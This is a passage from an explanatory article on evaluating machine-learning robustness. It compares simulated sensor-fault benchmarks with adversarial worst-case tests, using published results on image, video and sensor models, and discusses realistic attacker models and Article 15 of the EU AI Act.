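| $q=10$ | 7.94 | 3.73 |
| Worst of ten random draws, on average | 6.86 | 4.00 |
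| Maximum | 10.00 | 4.00 |
| Maximum after ignoring 10% ($\rho=0.1$) | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Model A has the better mean, but B is already slightly ahead at $q=2$. Ignoring the worst 10% puts A ahead again, because it removes A's only serious failure. The worst-of-ten score for A is below 10 because ten random draws miss the harmful fault about a third of the time.

Robey and colleagues object that $q$ is hard to interpret. In the example, A scores 7.94 with $q=10$, fairly near the maximum. If the harmful fault occurred once in a million draws instead of once in ten, the same $q$ would give about 2.5. The meaning of $\rho$ is easier to state. For a classifier with $\rho=0.01$, an image counts as broken if more than 1% of the perturbations cause an error. When Robey and colleagues trained networks for this goal on CIFAR-10, their method beat all the alternatives they tested by six percentage points.

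The measure also makes it easier to compare models fairly, because the tester can estimate it without searching and can give every model the same random faults. If a model makes no errors on an input under 300 independently drawn faults, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such faults cause an error, since $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$. To be equally confident that fewer than one in a million do, the tester would need about three million draws.

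The 1% applies to the distribution the tester draws from. If the tester draws uniformly over all severities but severe faults are rare in the plant, the share of real faults that cause errors may be much lower. Even a correct distribution doesn't help a buyer who expects an attacker, because the attacker can choose a perturbation from the ignored 1%.

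## What do the two tests say about failures after deployment?

Neither test directly measures how often a model will fail in use. A tester can estimate that rate from fixed-fault results if the simulated faults affect models as real ones do and the tester knows how often each fault occurs. An adversarial score doesn't include how often perturbations occur in use, and it is useful for security only if the limits on perturbations in the test match what real attackers can do.

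### Do simulated faults predict recorded ones?

Most of the evidence comes from images and video. Simulated faults separate strong models from weak ones fairly well, but they can rank models of similar strength in the wrong order.

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on multiple-choice questions about driving videos. In one set of videos, software added the rain, snow, darkness or fog. The other set was filmed in real bad weather or at night. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models of similar size.

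| Condition | MiniCPM-V 4.5, simulated | Cosmos-Reason2, simulated | MiniCPM-V 4.5, recorded | Cosmos-Reason2, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 64.3 | 60.8 | 67.9 | 74.2 |
| Snow | 62.5 | 58.8 | 67.6 | 71.9 |
| Night | 65.3 | 63.1 | 69.3 | 74.3 |
| Fog | 63.3 | 62.7 | 74.3 | 86.3 |

MiniCPM-V 4.5 leads in all four simulated conditions and trails in all four recorded ones. The simulated weather may not be the cause, because the two sets also differ in their scenes and questions, as He and colleagues point out. Cosmos-Reason2 might lead on the recorded scenes even in clear weather, but those videos have no clear-weather versions to test this.

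The reversal is also not typical. Across all 23 models, the published accuracies on simulated and recorded driving videos have a rank correlation of about 0.87. A buyer could use the simulated test to draw up a shortlist, but not to choose between two models a few points apart.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, ran a similar comparison on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They applied the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C at the middle severity and compared the results with those on photographs taken in real snow, fog, rain and darkness. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of results would mean that the fit to a straight line is perfect, so the simulated results predict the real ones exactly.

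| Simulated corruption | Recorded condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost predicts performance in real fog better than simulated fog does. The simulated snow has the highest correlation, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow. A realistic appearance is therefore a poor guide to whether a simulation will rank models correctly. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range of real weather photographs, but this doesn't show whether models would rank the same way in real weather.

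These correlations partly reflect each network's general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, removed this effect. They first fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a model's accuracy on a new test set from its accuracy on the standard one, using 78 models with no special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is how far it exceeds the prediction:

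$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test set usually score 68% on the new set, a model that scores 80% on the standard set and 71% on the new set has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in this way. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set, had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to PGD attacks. These low correlations are good evidence that neither test measures robustness in general, but they are weak evidence about real faults because ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, not pictures from failing cameras. Standard accuracy also predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly for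 ordinary models, which left little variation for any robustness score to explain.

Adversarial training did help with one natural change. When Taori and colleagues scored models on the worst of several nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points more accurate than predicted from their standard accuracy. But the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were still 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary version, because adversarial training had lowered their standard accuracy so much.

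### Photographs from a badly set camera

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested conditions closer to equipment faults by changing the settings of a real camera. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them at different sensitivities, shutter speeds and apertures, with the ceiling lamps on or off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 after three kinds of fine-tuning.

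| Changes to the training images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Basic digital changes, such as altered colours | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Basic and advanced digital changes | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Basic and advanced changes, plus real photographs at varied settings | 57.9% | 53.7% |

The advanced digital changes raised accuracy on the simulated corruptions by 5.7 points and lowered it on the real photographs by 1.3 points. A drop that small might not recur in another training run, but the gain did not carry over to the real photographs. Training on photographs from the same testbed raised accuracy on both tests.

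Some faults are better fixed outside the model, for example by changing the camera's settings. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 32.2% of photographs of images on a screen when the camera set its own exposure, and 80.1% at the best manual settings. Baek and colleagues chose those settings by their accuracy on the test images, so a real camera controller would probably gain less. They also warn that a screen doesn't reflect light as a solid object does. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) added 192,000 photographs of objects that do not emit light, taken under a wider range of lighting.

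A simulated test can also lose its predictive value once developers train on the simulation. He et al. fine-tuned one model on their simulated videos with two different learning rates. Both versions scored about 87% on simulated validation videos, but on the recorded videos one scored 81.8% and the other 75.0%, which was lower than the original model's 76.7%.

For sensor data, Windmann and colleagues describe SensorFault-Bench as a way to screen forecasting models. They say that the people who deploy a model must then validate their choice against the faults recorded in their own deployment.

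### From fault frequencies to an expected error

Let $\pi_p$ be the share of predictions that a model makes while fault $p$ is present, with $p=0$ for no fault, and let $e_p(f)$ be its average error at those times. The expected error in use is

$$\sum_p \pi_p\,e_p(f).$$

Here are invented errors for two heart-rate models, in beats per minute.

| | No fault | Noise | Stuck sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
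| Model A | 3.0 | 5 | 20 |
| Model B | 3.2 | 12 | 8 |

A benchmark that weights the two faults equally gives an error of 12.5 for A and 10 for B, but the better choice depends on where the wristbands are used.

| No fault | Noise | Stuck sensor | Expected error, A | Expected error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 2% | 8% | 4.40 | 3.76 |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.14 | 3.26 |

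In the first two rows, faults are present 10% of the time, and the better model depends on which fault is more common. In the third row, stuck sensors are still four times as common as noise, but faults are so rare that A's lower clean error makes it the better model. The formula works for mean absolute or mean squared errors. A tester with root-mean-square errors must square them first.

The frequencies must count affected predictions, not incidents. If a model forecasts every hour from the last 96 hours of data, a one-hour spike stays in its input for 96 forecasts. Eight well-separated spikes a year would therefore affect 768 of the year's 8,760 forecasts, or nearly 9%, although the sensor was wrong for only eight hours.

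These numbers would naturally come from maintenance records. Where none exist, an engineer can start from expert judgement. In *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2025), a study of an electric bicycle, an expert rated each fault separately for criticality, plausibility and frequency. Such ratings are opinions, so it makes sense to check whether the preferred model changes across a range of frequencies.

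Simulated faults can have almost nothing in common with the faults that occur in practice. *DataTrace* (2026) tests language models on tracing errors in data pipelines to their cause, and compares injected faults with ten real incidents. Almost all the real incidents were mistakes in the pipeline's logic that produced no visible error message. The injected faults were spread over structural failures, and the two distributions of fault types did not overlap. Three models ranked in the same order on both sets, but this would happen by chance one time in six.

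### Failures that a replay of single faults leaves out

Testing one fault at a time is reasonable for a device with few sensors. But suppose a machine has 20 sensors, each faulty 2% of the time and independently of the others. Exactly one is faulty 27% of the time, and two or more are faulty 6% of the time. So when at least one sensor is faulty, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that several are. A shared power supply or cable would raise that fraction.

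Feedback changes what the model receives. For example, suppose a heating controller holds a room at 20 °C, and its sensor starts to read 2 °C too low. A replay test subtracts 2 °C from the recorded temperature, so the model gets a reading of 18 °C with normal heating power. In the real room, the controller heats until the sensor reads 20 °C again. The room is then at 22 °C, and the model gets a normal temperature reading with unusually high heating power. A model that handles the replayed input well could still handle this one badly.

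The fault may also be in the target, the sensor whose readings are used as the correct answers. Suppose this sensor sticks at 20 °C while the true temperature rises to 25 °C. A forecaster that repeats the last reading has a measured error of zero, while a better one that works out 25 °C from the other sensors has a measured error of 5 °C. SensorFault-Bench excludes such faults. They also complicate any comparison with recorded failures, because the tester needs a second sensor or some other record of the true value. With a simulated fault, the tester still has the clean recording.

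### Do attackers act as adversarial tests assume?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real situations that match the usual test, in which an attacker makes a tiny change to an input that someone else chose. They grouped attackers by the inputs each can submit.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | No convincing case found |
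| A given input with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, altered to evade copyright detection |
| Any input that looks genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past a camera and a guard |
| Any input that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
| Any input | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The people who stream the boxing match can crop the picture or film it from a television, because their viewers will tolerate the result. Either change alters most pixel values by far more than a budget of 8/255 allows. A detector with high robust accuracy at that budget could therefore still miss the stream.

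Gilmer and colleagues discuss road signs, a common example in research on small perturbations. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, without any knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues question whether a classifier that resists tiny perturbations is worth having if it makes more mistakes on unaltered signs.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) compared research with practice. The few recorded attacks on machine-learning systems mostly involved guesswork or simple rules of thumb. By contrast, of 88 papers on attacks or defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% dealt with computer vision.

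Apruzzese and colleagues explain the gap mainly by cost. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argues that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, not running the optimisation. Criminals also have many cheaper methods that already get past detection. The model is usually only one component of a larger system, and an attacker often can't observe its output, let alone its gradients.

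This evidence is limited because few attacks on such systems become public, and an attack that nobody notices leaves no record. Later papers that repeat the claim don't always add new evidence. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this.

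An attacker may find an adversarial perturbation without computing a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, tests them and keeps the best. A score based on gradients is therefore still relevant to this attacker, provided the test allows the changes the attacker can make.

### The case for preparing for the worst

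Past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones, because attackers respond to defences. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence must withstand attacks that nobody has developed yet, and Apruzzese and colleagues accept that no one can rule out more capable attackers. A worst-case score has an advantage here if it comes with a certificate, which holds whether the attacker uses gradients, random search or a method not yet invented.

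That protection covers only changes within the budget, so it does nothing against a cropped video or a bag over a sign. Without a certificate, a future attack may succeed even within the budget. The argument therefore supports testing the worst case among the changes that attackers can plausibly make, which may be very different from small changes to every pixel.

It also matters whether the attacker adapts to the defender's model. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker who doesn't is producing inputs from some distribution. The defender can collect examples of those inputs and train on them, as when a spammer sends the same altered pictures to every mail service. Once the spammer starts adjusting the pictures to get past one filter, the old examples understate the danger to that filter.

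### Faults that somebody causes

Wind or a vandal can knock down a stop sign. The image from a car's camera is the same either way, but the vandal can choose the junction and the time. Suppose a blank camera image would cause an accident at only one moment in a thousand. If the camera fails at one random moment, the chance of an accident is 0.1%. Someone who can recognise a dangerous moment and blind the camera with a bright light can make an accident almost certain.

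A fixed-fault average therefore understates the risk from a fault that an attacker can trigger, even if the formula for the fault is exactly right. The tester should instead search for the worst time, place and duration the attacker could choose. A good remedy may cover both accidental and triggered faults. Gilmer and colleagues note that self-driving cars must cope with missing stop signs anyway, and a car that does so safely is also harder to attack by removing a sign.

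Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats the two kinds of failure separately. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of critical infrastructure. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses, and calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err ("adversarial examples" or "model evasion").

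The article doesn't specify a perturbation budget or list the sensor faults to test, so developers have to justify the tests they choose. Good results on simulated sensor faults are evidence of compliance with paragraph 4, but only weak evidence of robustness to the adversarial examples covered by paragraph 5. Deliberately blinding a camera arguably falls under both paragraphs, because it is an attack that causes a sensor fault.
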